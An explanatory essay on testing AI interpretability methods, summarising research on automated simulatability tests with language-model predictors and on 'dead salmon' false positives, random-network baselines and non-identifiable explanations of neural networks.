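Researchers often test explanations of AI systems by asking a language model to predict a system's outputs. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated how much success in these tests depends on the explanations.

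The systems they explained were text classifiers, which sort texts into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative or biographies by occupation. The predictor was a language model that was always told what the task was. In some versions it also saw 20 texts with the classifier's decisions, an explanation of how the classifier worked, or both. It then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 new texts. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. A predictor that ignored the classifier and always labelled the texts correctly would therefore score about 50%.

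Predictors that saw only the names of the classes, without any decisions or explanation, still scored above 70% on several datasets. To do so, they had to agree with at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Perhaps the same texts misled both the predictors and the classifier.

The explanations then added little. The most useful kind, which listed words for the concepts the classifier seemed to rely on, generally raised the scores of three of the four predictors by only one to three percentage points. Written reasons didn't reliably help any predictor. The fourth predictor, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower with every kind of explanation. On one set of film reviews, predictors that saw only the class names gave the correct label more than 90% of the time, but agreed with the classifier only about as often as random guesses would.

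Two methods gave very different explanations but both averaged 71.2% on the group of texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons. For biographies of dentists, one method's main concept was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which it listed as counting against the class, while the other listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as counting in favour. Explicitly telling the predictor to imitate the classifier, even where it disagreed, generally lowered its scores.

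Poché and colleagues think the predictors mostly solved the classification task themselves. Explanations helped most where the task was hard, as in telling anger from annoyance, which supports this idea. Poché and colleagues say their results are consistent with it but don't prove that the predictors ignored the explanations, which may also have contained little useful information.

A no-explanation baseline, such as the one in the NSG, removes the credit for predictions that the predictor gets right by solving the task itself. But the small gain that remains is hard to interpret. A true explanation adds nothing to the score if the predictor ignores it, so a low score is weak evidence that an explanation is false.

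### An explanation that gives away the answer

In earlier work, Poché and other researchers tried to prevent this shortcut by hiding the class names. The predictor saw only labels such as "Class_0" and had to work out what each label meant from the examples and explanations.

To test this remedy, Poché and colleagues wrote an empty explanation that gives each class's name as its only concept. If Class_0 stands for surgeons, for example, the explanation links Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". It contains nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons or when it confuses them with physicians. This explanation changed the average score by only 0.2 points when the class names were visible. When the names were hidden, it beat every other concept method they tested, scoring 2.2 points above the next best and 13.8 points above no explanation.

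A no-explanation baseline can't detect this problem because the explanation does improve the predictions, by helping the predictor decode the labels. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve it either, since a phrase like "performs operations" would reveal the same thing.

Their main recommendation is to include a leaking explanation of this kind in every test with hidden labels. If a serious method can't beat it, the method's score may come from leaks too. They also recommend these controls:

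- choosing more of the texts that the classifier gets wrong
- using new or difficult tasks that the predictor can't easily solve from what it already knows
- using several predictors and reporting the results for each
- repeating the test often enough for stable estimates, and reporting the size of an effect as well as its statistical significance

The classifier's mistakes are particularly useful because they are the cases where solving the task and predicting the classifier give different answers. But a test made up mostly of mistakes would be a poor measure of how well an explanation works on ordinary inputs.

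The test with hidden names used a single predictor and covered only concept explanations, so feature attributions and self-explanations may leak less or more. All the predictors were fairly small language models that answered without writing out their reasoning, so stronger predictors might give different results.

### A dead salmon and a random network

An explanation can also fit a system well when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans using a method that was standard at the time. They found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. This happened because they had run a great many comparisons without correcting for their number. If 1,000 measurements are unrelated to an outcome and each has a 5% chance of looking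 significant, about 50 will.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and that it is harder to fix there. A "dead salmon", in the paper's sense, is any case in which a full analysis of a system that lacks the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. Saliency maps that still look plausible when a network's weights are randomised are an example. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find apparently interpretable features in random networks.

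The paper's experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to read some property of a text from a network's activations. The researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. The researchers then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the real BERT did not do significantly better than those on the random copies at any layer.

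A random network probably does this well because it scrambles information about the words in a review without destroying it, and a word like "terrible" shows whether the review is positive. The probe's success is therefore poor evidence that BERT computes whether a review is positive. In a test on parts of speech, BERT's middle layers did beat the random copies, but by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing.

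The comparison gives a formal test. If a researcher analyses B random networks and k of them score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, the result can still be significant at the usual 5% level, but only if none of them does as well as the real one, which gives a p of 1/21, or about 0.048.

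This control estimates how often the analysis would have succeeded without the mechanism. Randomising every weight in the control network tests whether training made a difference at all, while randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers add anything to what the network has already learned about individual words. Neither test shows that the explanation is the right one, since several rival explanations may fit the trained network better than they fit a random one.

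### When several explanations fit

A small network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how this can happen. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To find out which units produce the output, a researcher tests each candidate explanation by switching off the units it leaves out.

| Explanation | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
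|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *The real network* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the researcher looks only at ordinary inputs, three of the explanations predict every output correctly. This is an example of non-identifiability, in which incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because that rules out the true one, which is the longest of the three, and leaves A and B tied. The researcher can identify the true explanation by setting each unit to 1 while the input is 0.

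The paper attributes non-identifiability to two conditions. Underspecification means there is too little evidence to choose between many possible models, as when several probes fit the same reviews but would disagree about new ones. Researchers can reduce it by restricting the range of explanations they allow, for example to very simple probes. Overdetermination means the network contains more than one sufficient mechanism, such as A and B in the refused applicant's case. Researchers can reduce it by testing the system more stringently, usually with more precise interventions.

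To make such choices explicit, the authors treat an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that answers chosen causal questions about the system. A researcher has to decide which questions to ask and how much weight each gets (μ), which explanations to allow, and how to measure an error (D). The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(true answer to q, answer according to e)

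Suppose a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0. The explanations "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" all have an error of 0 if μ contains only the two ordinary inputs. If μ gives all four columns equal weight, "A and B" still has an error of 0, but the other two each have an error of 1/4. When explanations tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. When even the best one has a large error, none of the allowed explanations describes the system well.

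Real networks have many more candidate explanations. The paper cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who exhaustively studied very small networks and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including for random networks. Many incompatible circuits remained even after they kept only those that reproduced the behaviour and had no unnecessary parts.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction, in which researchers match the steps of a proposed algorithm to patterns in a network's activity and test the match by swapping activity between runs. They proved that existing methods of this kind can, in general, find an explanation for a random network. These methods map the network's activity to the algorithm's steps, and a flexible enough mapping can produce a match even if the network doesn't carry out the algorithm.

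If the mapping is flexible enough, an account can survive such experiments and still be far from the truth, as happens with random networks. This weakens the argument that such a result would be a miracle. The argument is stronger when researchers limit the mapping before they test it.

### Is there one true explanation?

Realists, who think that a network carries out a particular algorithm whether or not anyone can identify it, can reply that researchers should run better experiments. Adding questions can reduce, but never increase, the number of explanations that answer all of them perfectly. In the network with two units, two more interventions were enough. Researchers can also test networks more thoroughly than brains, because they can record every internal state, change any of them, and build as many random networks for comparison as they like.

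But the researcher in that example knew which units to change. In a large network, one pathway may take over only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it. Because of Sutter and colleagues' proof, realists also have to say which mappings are too flexible to count, and they can't settle that by doing more swaps between runs.

Pragmatists respond that explanations of a neural network are better or worse answers to stated questions, and that no single explanation is the correct one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view, but holds that once a researcher has fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, which explanation does best is a matter of fact. The paper concedes that researchers can choose questions that favour a particular explanation, and asks only that they make their choice public. A bank could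 meet that standard with an unfair choice of altered applications, provided it published them.

The pragmatic view is convincing about usefulness but less so about truth. Someone who wants only to predict the outputs of the intact two-unit network can do so just as well while believing that A alone produces them. But "B plays no part" is false of that network, whatever anyone wants to know. The authors say that their argument doesn't require rejecting realism, and that realists, like everyone else, need evidence that singles out one explanation.

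The disagreement therefore matters most for interventions that nobody has tried yet. Suppose the output is harmful, and an engineer removes A because she believes that A alone produces it. Every earlier prediction from her explanation was correct, but the network still produces the harmful output through B.
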